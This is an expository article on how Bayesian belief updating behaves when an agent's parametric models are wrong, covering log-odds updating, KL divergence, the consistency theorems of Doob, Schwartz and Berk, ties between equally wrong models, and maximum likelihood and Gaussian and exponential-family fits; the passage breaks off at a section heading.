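# How belief updating fails under model misspecification: hypotheses that a wrong parametric family cannot tell apart

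## How belief updating is meant to work, and what a wrong model is

Bayesian updating is a method for revising beliefs using evidence. An agent, which may be a person, a research community or a computer program, starts by dividing its belief among rival claims about the world, called hypotheses. After each observation, it shifts belief toward the hypotheses that gave the observation a high probability and away from those that gave it a low one. Statisticians use the method to estimate quantities and compare theories, and economists use it to describe how people learn. Much of its appeal comes from theorems, most of them from the mid-twentieth century, according to which enough evidence leads the agent to the truth from almost any starting point.

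Those theorems assume that the agent has the right probability models. Under misspecification, none of the models the agent considers matches the process that really produces the observations. This is common, because nearly every model simplifies. The agent can then become certain of something false. Two hypotheses that differ in the world may also make the same predictions in the agent's model, so that no amount of evidence shifts belief from one to the other. Both outcomes can occur even when the agent follows the updating rule perfectly.

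### Bayes' rule in log odds

Statisticians call the agent's belief before the data the prior and its belief afterwards the posterior. For a hypothesis A and data x, Bayes' rule reads

P(A | x) = P(x | A) × P(A) / P(x)

The factor P(x | A) is the likelihood, the probability that the agent's model gives to the observed data if A is true. The denominator P(x) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posteriors add up to one. Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian Statistics*, advise their students to remember the rule as a reweighting, in which the agent multiplies each hypothesis's starting weight by its likelihood and then rescales the results.

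Dividing the rule for A by the rule for a rival B removes P(x) altogether:

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = ( P(x | A) / P(x | B) ) × ( P(A) / P(B) )

The odds of a hypothesis after seeing the data equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrates this with a medical test. One person in a hundred has the condition, and the test comes out positive for 95 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is therefore 95/5, or 19. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 19 to 99, and a patient who tests positive has only about a 16 per cent chance of having the condition.

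Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds after = log odds before + ln( P(x | A) / P(x | B) )

If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, the likelihood of a whole series is the product of the single likelihoods, and its logarithm is their logarithms' sum. Each observation therefore adds its own log-likelihood ratio to the log odds, and the order of arrival makes no difference. In another of Liang's examples, a drug cures three patients in four if it is good and one in four if it is bad. Each cure adds ln 3, about 1.10, to the log odds in favour of "good", and each failure subtracts the same amount. If the drug is good, the log odds rise by about 0.55 per patient on average. A sceptic who gives the drug a 1 per cent chance of being good starts with log odds of −4.6 and, if cures arrive at the average rate, reaches even odds after eight or nine patients and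 99 per cent confidence after about seventeen. By the law of large numbers, the share of cures tends to three quarters, so the log odds grow without limit and belief in the true hypothesis tends to one.

### Where the likelihoods come from

This arithmetic takes the three quarters and the one quarter as given. Before an agent can update its beliefs, it must give each hypothesis a likelihood, normally by picking a distribution from a family it knows how to handle. Bayes' rule covers only the update, so an agent can apply the rule correctly to likelihoods that are badly wrong.

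Every hypothesis comes with two distributions. Its data law is the distribution that would generate the observations if the hypothesis were true. Its fitted model is the distribution the agent uses in place of the data law. In the textbook drug example, the two are assumed to be the same. Outside textbooks, a hypothesis is usually a verbal claim about something like a disease or an economy. The facts about the disease or economy determine the data law, while the agent's choice of parametric family limits what the fitted model can be.

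The usual choice is a parametric family, a set of distributions indexed by a fixed, finite list of numbers. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the standard example of Gaussians, or bell curves, each specified by its mean and variance. Both can be calculated from the first two moments of the data, which are the average of the values and the average of their squares. Parametric families are easy to compute with, while nonparametric models, whose flexibility can grow with the data, need more computation but assume less about the shape of the distribution the data come from.

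A narrow family can miss the shape of a mixture, which is a distribution made by drawing at random from one of several component distributions. Suppose a hypothesis states that a beetle population contains two varieties in equal numbers, one about 8 millimetres long and the other about 12, each varying around its own average with a standard deviation of 1. The data law is then a mixture with two peaks, a mean of 10 and a variance of 5. An agent that knows only Gaussians, and picks the one with this mean and variance, will expect lengths near 10 millimetres to be the most common. They are actually scarce, and the agent overestimates their frequency by a factor of more than three. No choice of mean and variance gives a Gaussian two peaks.

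This agent is misspecified even if "two varieties" is true and on its list of hypotheses. Under Liang's definition, an agent is correctly specified if its prior gives positive probability to the true parameter value and it knows the true distribution of the signals for each value. An agent can therefore be misspecified because it leaves the truth off its list, or because it lists the truth but attaches the wrong likelihood to it. The two problems are mathematically the same, since in both cases the true distribution of the data is missing from the set of models that the agent updates with, and writers on the subject often treat them as one. But the difference matters a good deal to an agent that wants to know which claim about the world is true.

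The second step does not reveal errors in the first, because it only compares hypotheses with one another. Liang considers an agent who sees an unbroken run of the same signal. Suppose, in the drug example, that all twenty of twenty patients recover. Under "good", the chance of that is about 3 in 1,000, which ought to cast some doubt on the cure rate of three in four. But under "bad", the chance is about one in a trillion, so the agent becomes almost certain that the drug is good and keeps predicting that a quarter of future patients will not recover.

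### Measuring how wrong a model is

The standard measure of the gap between a model and a data law is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with the model instead of the data law. For a data law p and a model q over a finite set of outcomes,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

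Take a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One model says 50 per cent, another 80 per cent. Their divergences from the data law are

D(0.6‖0.5) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.1094 − 0.0893 ≈ 0.020 nats

D(0.6‖0.8) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ −0.1726 + 0.2773 ≈ 0.105 nats

The second model's error in the heads rate is twice the first's, and its loss per toss is about five times as large. Most of that loss comes from tails, which the model gives half their actual probability.

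When the true model is among the candidates, the KL divergence from it to a false model is the average amount each toss adds to the log odds in favour of the truth. If an agent is comparing the true rate of 0.6 with a rate of 0.5, each toss adds 0.020 on average, so an agent that starts from even odds needs about 230 tosses to reach 100 to 1. Against a rate of 0.8, it needs about 44.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so no model predicts better on average than the data law itself. It adds up over independent observations, so the divergence for a hundred tosses is a hundred times that for one. It generally changes if the two distributions are swapped. For example, D(0.8‖0.6) is about 0.092, while D(0.6‖0.8) is about 0.105. The data law is written first because the average is taken over the data it generates.

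### The promise that evidence decides

The drug example had two hypotheses and two possible outcomes. Does updating also lead to the truth in more general cases? *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces the first positive answer to Laplace. The American probabilist Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem, which he presented at a colloquium in Lyon in the summer of 1948 and published in 1949. According to Locker (2009), in *Doob at Lyon*, the theorem was one of two applications of Doob's theory of martingales, and the only listener to ask about the talk was the statistician C. R. Rao, who wanted to know whether the method could work without a prior.

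Doob's theorem concerns consistency, meaning that belief concentrates on the data law as observations accumulate. Suppose we draw a hypothesis at random from the agent's prior, then draw independent observations from that hypothesis's data law. If no two hypotheses have the same data law, a condition called identifiability, then with probability one the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis we drew. Doob published only an outline of the proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives it in full.

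From the agent's own point of view, belief in any hypothesis is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. An agent that expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have a reason to be more confident today. A martingale that stays between zero and one must converge, and this one converges to the belief the agent would hold after seeing the entire infinite sequence of data. That sequence determines its data law, because the frequency of each kind of outcome settles at its true probability, and under identifiability the data law determines the hypothesis. The agent's belief therefore converges to certainty in the true hypothesis.

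Doob's theorem holds "with probability one" according to the agent's own prior. An agent that puts all its belief on a single hypothesis therefore satisfies the theorem trivially, and learns nothing if that hypothesis is false. Critics have held this against Doob's result. Miller thinks this criticism partly misses the point, because a prior spread over the whole of a finite-dimensional parameter space leaves only a negligible set of exceptions, meaning parameter values for which belief fails to converge to the truth. But he grants that the theorem cannot be used to tell whether a particular value is an exception. The difficulty disappears when the list of hypotheses is finite or countable, because belief then converges to the truth whenever the truth had positive prior probability, as Szabó and van der Vaart note. It becomes serious when the parameter space has infinitely many dimensions.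 David Freedman showed in 1963 that the exceptions can then make up nearly the whole space, in a topological sense, even when observations have only countably many possible values.

Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, replaced the guarantee for almost every hypothesis with two conditions that can be checked for a given truth. First, the prior must put positive weight on the models within any given KL divergence of the data law, however small. Second, for any neighbourhood of the data law, some statistical test must distinguish the law from all the models outside the neighbourhood, with error rates that shrink to zero uniformly. The first condition keeps the average likelihood of the models near the data law from falling, relative to the law's own likelihood, at any fixed exponential rate. The second makes the likelihood of the distant models fall at such a rate. The posterior weight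 of the distant models depends on the ratio of their likelihood to that of the nearby models, so it shrinks to zero.

One of Schwartz's examples shows why closeness to the truth is not enough. The observations lie between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis is labeled by a number θ between 0 and ½. At θ = 0 the data law is uniform. At a small positive θ it is almost uniform, except that values below θ are next to impossible. Suppose the truth is θ = 0. Under a hypothesis with a small positive θ, values below θ still occur a fraction θ of the time, and each adds roughly 1/θ nats to the hypothesis's log loss, so its divergence from the truth stays near one nat however small θ becomes. The hypotheses nearest the truth therefore predict badly, and slightly worse than those a little further away. Schwartz proved that if the prior thins out fast enough toward zero, the agent's estimate never settles on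 zero, although every interval around zero has positive prior probability. With a uniform prior the estimate does settle there, so the KL condition, though sufficient for consistency, is not necessary.

Belief updating is guaranteed to find the true hypothesis, given enough data, under two conditions. The prior must allow for the distribution that generates the data and put enough weight on or near it, and the hypotheses must predict different data.

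An agent whose hypotheses are all false breaks the first condition, and a theorem that Robert Berk proved in 1966 describes where its belief settles. Equally wrong hypotheses, whose different fitted models lie at the same KL divergence from the data law, also break the first condition but satisfy the second. Same-fit hypotheses have different data laws but the same best fit in the agent's family, so they break the second condition inside the agent's model but not in the world. Nonparametric models can include the data law, but their spaces are so large that the prior may still put too little weight near it. An agent that chooses its own experiments can break the second condition by never running the ones that would distinguish its hypotheses.

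When an agent has to learn its likelihoods, its early estimates are approximations, so the true data distribution may be missing from the models it updates with. If the agent doesn't know how reliable its signals are, different combinations of hypothesis and reliability may predict the same data. For example, a cure rate of three in four fits a good drug under one assignment of cure rates to good and bad drugs, and a bad drug if those rates are swapped.

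## 1966: where belief settles when every hypothesis is false

Doob and Schwartz proved that belief concentrates on the data law when the agent's models include it. Robert Berk dropped that assumption in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). He showed that belief still concentrates as observations accumulate, but on those of the agent's models with the smallest KL divergence from the data law. If only one model attains that minimum, the agent becomes certain of it, even though it is false. If several do, belief may keep shifting among them forever.

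### Two false hypotheses

With two hypotheses the result needs only the law of large numbers. Suppose hypotheses A and B have fitted models a and b, and independent observations come from a data law p that equals neither. Each observation x adds ln( a(x) / b(x) ) to the log odds in favour of A. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) splits this step into two parts:

ln( a(x) / b(x) ) = ln( p(x) / b(x) ) − ln( p(x) / a(x) )

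Over data from p, the first part averages D(p‖b) and the second averages D(p‖a). The law of large numbers says that the average of n steps tends to the difference between them, so for large n

log odds after n observations ≈ log odds before + n × ( D(p‖b) − D(p‖a) )

If a is closer to the data law p than b is, the log odds grow without limit and belief in A tends to one, even if a does not equal p. Any error the two models share cancels when their divergences are subtracted, so an agent comparing two very poor models becomes certain just as fast as one comparing two good models with the same difference in divergence.

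Take the coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and an agent that considers only the rates 0.5 and 0.8. Their divergences from the data law are about 0.020 and 0.105 nats, so the log odds in favour of 0.5 grow by about 0.085 per toss. After 100 tosses they have typically grown by 8.45, which makes the odds about 4,700 to 1. The same figure comes straight from the likelihoods of sixty heads and forty tails:

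(0.5/0.8)^60 × (0.5/0.2)^40 ≈ 4,700

An agent that started from even odds is now 99.98 per cent sure that the coin is fair.

Single runs scatter widely around this figure because replacing one tail with a head divides the odds by four. With 65 heads, the odds are less than 5 to 1. With 67 or more, which happens in about 9 per cent of runs, the agent favours 0.8. But the average growth is proportional to the number of tosses, while the scatter is proportional only to its square root, so after 1,000 tosses the agent favours 0.8 in fewer than one run in 10,000.

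How long this takes depends on the gap between the two divergences. In an example from Liang, a signal takes its first value with probability 2/3, but the agent considers only 4/5 and 1/2. The divergence is 0.049 nats for 4/5 and 0.057 for 1/2, so belief converges to 4/5. Because the gap is 0.008 nats per observation, the odds take about 580 observations to reach 100 to 1.

### Berk's theorem

The general theorem allows a set of parameters instead of two hypotheses. Let m be the smallest KL divergence from the distribution of the data to any model in the support of the prior, meaning the models the prior does not rule out. With probability one, the posterior probability of any neighborhood of the models that attain m, however small, tends to one as the sample grows.

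Berk used the term "asymptotic carrier" for the set on which the posterior concentrates. This set depends on the family of models, the support of the prior and the true distribution of the data, but not on how the prior spreads its weight within that support.

Two examples in Cosma Shalizi's blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) show how the prior's support affects where belief settles. The data come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −1 and +1, each with variance 1, so the data have mean 0 and variance 2. The agent's models are Gaussians with variance 1 and an unknown mean. If the prior covers every possible mean, the agent becomes certain that the mean is 0 and the variance 1, even though the sample variance converges to 2. If the prior instead excludes all means between −1 and +1, the best fit is unavailable and the carrier consists of −1 and +1.

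Berk's theorem needs conditions, and Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a convenient modern set:

- The parameters form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space.
- The probability density that a model gives to an observation y varies continuously with the parameter, and it differs from the true density by at most a factor M(y), where M has a finite average.
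- The prior density stays above some positive number over the whole set.

The second condition excludes, among other things, any model that assigns zero probability to an observation that can occur. A single such observation would permanently eliminate the model, however well it predicted everything else.

Their proof extends the argument for two hypotheses. For any one parameter, the law of large numbers makes the average log-likelihood, relative to the data law, converge to minus the parameter's divergence. The first two conditions make this convergence uniform, so that no distant parameter can keep up a lucky streak after the others have settled down. Now take a region C in which every divergence is at least m + ρ, for some positive ρ. After n observations, the likelihoods in C, again relative to the data law, are at most about e^(−n(m + ρ)). The parameters with divergence below m + ρ/2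 have some positive prior probability w, so they contribute at least about w × e^(−n(m + ρ/2)) to the denominator of Bayes' rule. Dividing one by the other gives

posterior probability of C ≤ (1/w) × e^(−nρ/2), approximately

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially. The prior affects it only through w, so a prior that gives the good models a thousandth of the weight merely delays the outcome by a fixed number of observations.

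### Equally wrong hypotheses

The proof shows that the posterior probability of every region outside the carrier goes to zero. It doesn't determine how the probability is distributed within the carrier, and Berk found that the posterior need not converge in any sense when the carrier contains more than one point.

Esponda and Pouzo credit Berk with the standard counterexample. A coin is fair, and the agent considers only the rates 0.25 and 0.75 for heads. By symmetry the two models are equally wrong. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.25 by three, and each head divides them by three, so

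log odds = log odds before + ln 3 × ( tails − heads )

This is a random walk with steps of equal size up and down. Such a walk passes every level, however high or low, and returns to its starting point infinitely often. Belief in 0.25 therefore keeps alternating between values arbitrarily close to one and arbitrarily close to zero, whatever prior the agent starts from. From even odds, a surplus of only three tails raises that belief to 96 per cent.

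The share of heads settles at one half, but belief does not, because the odds depend on the surplus of tails, whose typical size grows like the square root of the number of tosses. The law of large numbers implies only that this surplus divided by the number of tosses tends to zero. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, describes this as a failure of the common statistical habit of computing a quantity from the observed frequencies and trusting that it approximates what the true frequencies would give. The formula for the posterior gives exactly one half at every sample size when applied to the true frequencies, but when applied to the observed frequencies it gives a number near zero or one, each about half the time.

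Gaussian models allow an exact calculation. Write N(m, v) for the Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The agent's two models are N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), and the data come from N(0, 1), so each model's divergence from the data law is half a nat. The log-likelihood ratio for an observation x is

ln( N(1,1) at x / N(−1,1) at x ) = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

The squares cancel, so each observation adds twice its own value to the log odds. Starting from even odds, the log odds after n observations are 2S, where S is the sum of the data. S has mean zero and standard deviation √n.

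Either model has a posterior above 0.95 when the odds in its favour exceed 19 to 1, which requires log odds beyond ±2.94 and S beyond ±1.47. After 100 observations S has a standard deviation of 10, so it falls within ±1.47 in only about 12 per cent of runs. In the other 88 per cent, the agent is more than 95 per cent sure of one of two equally wrong models. The share of runs with this result is 64 per cent after 10 observations and 96 per cent after 1,000. In half of all runs, the odds in favour of one model exceed 700,000 to 1 after 100 observations.

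This confidence can last a long time, but it is not stable. In a quarter of runs, the agent favours a different model after 200 observations than after 100. The same is true between 1,000 and 2,000 observations, or over any other doubling, so reversals become rarer per observation but never stop.

In Shalizi's version, the agent has the same two models and starts from even odds, but the data come from the equal mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). The agent's first prediction is an average of its two models weighted by belief, so it matches the data distribution exactly. The data have variance 2, so the walk spreads faster than before, and after 100 observations one model has a posterior above 0.95 in about 92 per cent of runs. In those runs the agent expects one cluster where there are two, and it would have predicted better if it had never updated.

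Near ties matter too, because they behave like exact ties for a long time. Suppose the data come from N(0.05, 1) instead of N(0, 1). The model with mean +1 is now slightly closer, and the log odds in its favour grow by 0.1 per observation on average. But each step has a standard deviation of 2, so the expected total growth exceeds its standard deviation only after about 400 observations. After 100, the agent is more than 95 per cent sure of the worse model in about 26 per cent of runs. Berk's theorem still holds, and such mistakes are very rare by 10,000 observations.

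The factor n turns a small difference in average fit into a large difference in belief. Giordano suggests that this factor causes overconfidence when the models are wrong, but also notes that without something like it, an agent could never reliably find the better of two models that differ very little. Giordano is not sure how to resolve the paradox, or whether it needs resolving.

### Ties inside a continuous family

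So far, ties have arisen for an agent with only two isolated hypotheses. If the fair coin's agent had considered every rate between 0.25 and 0.75, the best fit would have been 0.5 and there would have been no tie. In some continuous families, ties cannot occur. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions under which belief converges to a single model and showed that exponential families, which include the Gaussian, binomial and Poisson distributions, meet them under mild assumptions. In a suitable parametrisation, the log-likelihoods of these families curve downward everywhere, so the divergence has only one lowest point.

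In some families, more than one distribution can fit best. Berk's 1970 paper ended with an open problem about Cauchy distributions, which look like bell curves but have tails so heavy that they have no mean. Bunke and Milhaud solved it in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models* (1998). If the true distribution meets some regularity conditions, belief concentrates on the best-fitting Cauchy distributions, and there is just one of these if the true density is symmetric with a single peak. If the density has two peaks, there may be more than one. Bunke and Milhaud cite a 1986 example by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, in which an agent uses Cauchy distributions to find the centre of a symmetric, two-peaked density. Two locations tie for the best fit, and neither is the centre.

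Bunke and Milhaud also strengthened Berk's theorem. His result concerns only the probability of regions, so a tiny probability on very distant parameters could still pull the posterior mean away from the best fit. They proved that the posterior's average distance from the carrier tends to zero, as does the average of any positive power of that distance. The parameter set may be unbounded, provided that distant models overlap less and less with the data law. The prior must also give some weight to the neighborhood of every point, but not too much close to any one. When the best fit is also unique, the posterior mean and most other common estimates converge to it.

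When the best fit is not unique, the posterior mean may not settle near any of the best fits. Bunke and Milhaud consider an agent that believes the variance of its data depends on the mean, through the formula a + b × mean². If a = b = 1 and the data come from N(0, 3), the two best fits are N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2). As data accumulate, the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability) is always near −1 or 1, though it may jump between them. The posterior mean, however, comes arbitrarily close to every value between −1 and 1, infinitely often. These values include zero, where the agent's model is N(0, 1), the worst fit in the interval. The posterior mean stays near such intermediate values only briefly, and at any given late time it is probably close to −1 or 1, with a chance of about one half for each.

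The full Gaussian family contains the true distribution, N(0, 3), so an agent that could choose the mean and variance separately would have found it. The tie arises because this agent considers only the distributions on a curve within that family, and two of them are equally close to the true one.

A carrier can also contain a continuum of parameters that all give the same distribution. The data then never change the relative weight of any two individual points, but they can still shift belief between regions. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows this with a worker who tries to explain a stagnant career. The worker's ability q and circumstances c both lie between 0 and 1, and d is a fixed number in between. In the worker's model, two measures of success equal q(c − d) and q(q − c) plus Gaussian noise. The true mean of both measures is zero, which the model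 can explain in two ways. Either ability is zero and circumstances can be anything, or ability and circumstances both equal d exactly, so that a capable worker's efforts happen to cancel out.

Both explanations fit perfectly, but after t observations belief spreads over all the parameters whose divergence is below roughly 1/t. Around the line q = 0, these parameters form a strip about 1/√t wide. Around the point (d, d), they form a disc about 1/√t in radius, so its area is about 1/t. The posterior odds in favour of zero ability therefore grow like √t, or by a factor of roughly 100 over 10,000 observations. In general, Jin measures how fast the volume of nearly perfect explanations shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and proves that belief concentrates where it shrinks most slowly. Belief concentrates in the same place under any smooth prior that is positive everywhere. It tends to favour explanations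 that need fewer exact coincidences, though it can favour one that needs more if those coincidences need to hold only loosely.

Jin's main theorem covers both correct and incorrect models, but it assumes that all the best-fitting parameters give the same distribution. It therefore doesn't apply to the coin with rates 0.25 and 0.75, and adds nothing to Berk's result for that case.

### Larger models and other kinds of data

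Nonparametric models can also be wrong, as when an agent allows any smooth curve for the relation between two variables but assumes the wrong distribution for the errors around it. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended Berk's theorem to such models and showed how fast belief concentrates.

The coin shows why they could not simply reuse the proofs for correct models. If the data law is in the model, the likelihood ratio of any rival to the truth has an average of exactly one, and this keeps the rivals in check. When the best fit is false, the average can be larger. With a true rate of 0.6, the likelihood ratio of 0.8 to the better model, 0.5, averages

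0.6 × (0.8/0.5) + 0.4 × (0.2/0.5) = 1.12

per toss. Over 100 tosses the average ratio is 1.12^100, or more than 80,000 in favour of the worse model, even though the typical ratio is about 4,700 to 1 against it. Rare runs with very many heads account for the whole discrepancy. Kleijn and van der Vaart tame them by raising the ratio to a power between zero and one before averaging. With a power of 0.2, the average for the coin falls to 0.992 per toss, and the chance that the worse model is ahead after n tosses is then at most 0.992^n.

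Their theorem has two main conditions, which resemble Schwartz's. Let ε be a distance that shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The prior must give a probability of at least e^(−Lnε²), for some constant L, to models whose divergence is within ε² of the minimum. The set of models must also be simple enough that those at each distance beyond ε from the best fit can be covered with at most e^(nε²) convex sets, each of which a statistical test can reject. Belief then concentrates within a constant multiple of ε of the best fit. If ε is n^(−1/3), for example, eight times as much data halves the distance.

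Suppose an agent wants to learn a regression curve, meaning the average of one variable for each value of another, and assumes Gaussian errors. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under their conditions, the agent's belief still converges to the true curve when the errors are not Gaussian, even though the agent ends up with a false distribution for the data.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show that conditions sufficient for belief to concentrate on the best fit when the model is correct may not suffice when it is wrong. In a correct model, any density with a small divergence from the data law must be close to it, but in a wrong model a density can have almost the minimal divergence and still lie far from the best fit. Ramamoorthi and colleagues construct a prior that puts weight on densities of nearly minimal divergence, as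 the usual condition requires, but none near the best fit. They also construct a prior that puts weight both on such densities and near the best fit, and belief still fails to concentrate on the best fit.

Belief in a set of densities does shrink to zero if the set is convex, meaning closed under mixing, and all its divergences exceed the minimum by some fixed amount. The densities outside a neighbourhood of the best fit don't generally form a convex set, so Ramamoorthi and colleagues cover them with convex pieces. They need extra assumptions to keep the divergences in each piece a fixed amount above the minimum and to limit the number of pieces. Their proofs avoid the statistical tests that Kleijn and van der Vaart had to build.

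These results all assume independent observations, and all but a preliminary extension by Ramamoorthi and colleagues also assume that the observations share one distribution. But in many real series, such as prices or weather, later observations depend on earlier ones. According to Esponda and Pouzo, Shalizi extended the concentration results to dependent data in 2009. Shalizi replaced the ordinary law of large numbers with a theorem from information theory, under which the average log-probability of a series approaches a constant as the series gets longer.

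In *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove a result that needs no assumption about where the data come from. For every possible sequence of data, belief concentrates exponentially fast on the models whose divergence from the observed frequencies is within any fixed margin ε of the minimum. The prior must give enough weight to the neighborhood of each model in its support, but the support can contain as few as two models. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the log-likelihood that a model gives to t observations is exactly −t times the model's divergence from the observed frequencies, plus a term that is the same for every model. The formula for two hypotheses therefore holds exactly when the observed frequencies replace the data law.

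For independent data, the observed frequencies approach the data law, so the bound gives a rate of convergence for Berk's theorem. For a suitable constant K, the probability that belief outside a neighbourhood of the carrier exceeds e^(−Kt) shrinks exponentially. The bound also applies to data that are not independent, including data that depend on the agent's earlier choices.

The margin ε cannot be removed. Fudenberg and colleagues return to the rates 0.25 and 0.75 and suppose that heads and tails alternate, starting with heads. After every odd toss heads lead by one, so 0.75 is the unique best fit to the observed frequencies. Yet the odds in its favour after these tosses are always 3 to 1, however long the sequence runs.

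## 1967 to 1982: the best fit as a projection, and hypotheses with the same fit

Berk worked with priors and posteriors, but many statisticians of the time estimated parameters by maximum likelihood. When the model is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the same limit as the posterior in Berk's theorem. This limit is the KL projection, the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the data law. Peter Huber proved in 1967 that the estimate converges under very general conditions. Hirotugu Akaike used the divergence to choose between models in 1973, and Halbert White based a theory of estimation with wrong models on it in 1982.

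In the most common families, the projection depends on only a few averages of the data, so hypotheses that give the same averages have the same best fit, however much they differ otherwise.

### Maximum likelihood under a wrong model

If a model gives an observation x the probability q(x), its log loss on that observation is −ln q(x). The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter with the lowest average log loss over the sample. As the sample grows, this average approaches the expected log loss under the data law p, which has two parts:

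expected log loss of q = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data distribution p, the expected log loss of a forecaster who uses p itself. It is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest expected log loss also has the smallest divergence from p. If there is only one such model, and the average log losses converge uniformly across the family, the estimate converges to that model.

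In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), White wrote that Berk and Huber, working independently, were apparently the first to study this convergence. Huber extended conditions that Abraham Wald had given for correct models, and Berk mentioned the connection with information theory only in passing. White made that connection central and called the estimate a quasi-maximum likelihood estimate, because the likelihood it maximises is not the true one.

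Akaike wanted a rule for choosing between models with different numbers of parameters, and he proposed judging a fitted model by its expected log-likelihood on new data. De Leeuw (2011) explains in *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, a commentary on Akaike's paper of the same title, that this criterion yields maximum likelihood as an approximation, because the average log-likelihood in a large sample is close to the expected one. But a model's score on the data used to fit it is too high, and the excess grows with the number of parameters.

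To correct for this, Akaike supposed that the truth lies in some large family and that the statistician fits a smaller one with k parameters. Close to the truth, twice the divergence behaves like a squared distance, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

distance²(estimate, truth) = distance²(projection, truth) + distance²(estimate, projection)

Using the smaller family introduces an error equal to the distance from the projection to the truth, and more data does not reduce it. For a model with k parameters, the squared distance from the estimate to the projection averages about k/n after n observations. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, is 2k minus twice the maximised log-likelihood, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest value. De Leeuw calls Akaike's 1973 article an ideas paper that gives few precise conditions, and notes that Akaike and his students later supplied rigorous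 versions.

Shalizi, in a review of White's later monograph, describes the resulting standard as a redefinition of consistency, under which an estimate only has to converge to the best approximation, not to the truth. This leaves open whether the best approximation is worth estimating.

*Models as Approximations I* (2014) argues that the slope of a least-squares line is a property of the population, which a statistician can estimate without believing that the relationship is linear. Every population with finite variances has such a line, even if its data follow a curve, just as a population has a median whether or not anyone has modelled it. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the idea to any regression whose parameters minimise an average loss or solve a set of estimating equations. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) adds that the bias in estimating the best approximation disappears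 at the usual rate as the sample grows, although the gap between that approximation and the truth remains.

All three papers stress that this target depends on where the data lie. Suppose y equals x² exactly. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares slope is 1, but if x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the slope is 3. Two research teams studying the same relationship could therefore converge to different answers without making any mistakes.

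The target is easiest to defend when we want to know something that the wrong model gets right. In 1984, Gouriéroux, Monfort and Trognon gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a wrong likelihood to recover the mean and variance of the data. A short calculation confirms that the Gaussian likelihood meets this condition.

### What a Gaussian fit keeps

Let the data law have mean μ and variance σ², with any shape at all. The expected log loss of the model N(m, v) is

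L(m, v) = ½ ln(2πv) + ( σ² + (μ − m)² ) / (2v)

The fitted mean m appears only in (μ − m)², so the best choice is m = μ. The derivative with respect to v is then 1/(2v) − σ²/(2v²), which is zero when v = σ². The KL projection is therefore N(μ, σ²), the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the data distribution. Skewness, the number of peaks and the weight of the tails do not appear in the formula, so they do not affect the fit.

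At the minimum, the expected log loss is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is also the entropy of N(μ, σ²). Subtracting the entropy of the data law gives the divergence that remains after the best possible fit:

D( p ‖ N(μ, σ²) ) = H( N(μ, σ²) ) − H(p)

The remaining error is thus the entropy of the Gaussian fit minus the entropy of the true distribution. Because a divergence is never negative, the Gaussian must have the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. An agent that uses the fit will treat the data as less predictable than they are. If the true distribution is uniform, for example, the difference is ½ ln(2πe/12), or about 0.18 nats per observation, however wide the interval is.

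### Exponential families

The same calculation works for any exponential family, a set of distributions of the form

q(x) = h(x) × exp( θ·T(x) − K(θ) )

Here T(x) is a fixed list of k functions of the data, θ is a list of k parameters, and K(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. For Gaussians, T(x) consists of x and x². Statisticians call these functions sufficient statistics, because the part of the likelihood that involves θ depends on the data only through the functions' totals over the sample.

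Under a data law p, the expected log loss is K(θ) − θ·E_p[T], plus a term that does not involve θ. The function K is convex, and its slope at θ is the model's own average of T. Setting the slope of the expected log loss to zero therefore gives

model's average of T = data law's average of T

If some member of the family meets this condition, it is the best fit. A Poisson fit depends only on the mean of the data, a gamma fit only on the mean and the average logarithm, and a Gaussian fit only on the mean and the variance.

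In these families, the right-angled triangle that Akaike used as an approximation is exact. Write q* for the best fit and q for any other member. The logarithm of q*(x)/q(x) is a weighted sum of the sufficient statistics plus a constant, so it has the same average under p as under q*. It follows that

D(p‖q) = D(p‖q*) + D(q*‖q)

When an agent compares two members of the family, the shared error D(p‖q*) cancels, so the log odds between them grow on average at exactly the rate they would if the data came from q*. Differences between p and q* can still make the growth more or less erratic.

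### Two hypotheses with one fit

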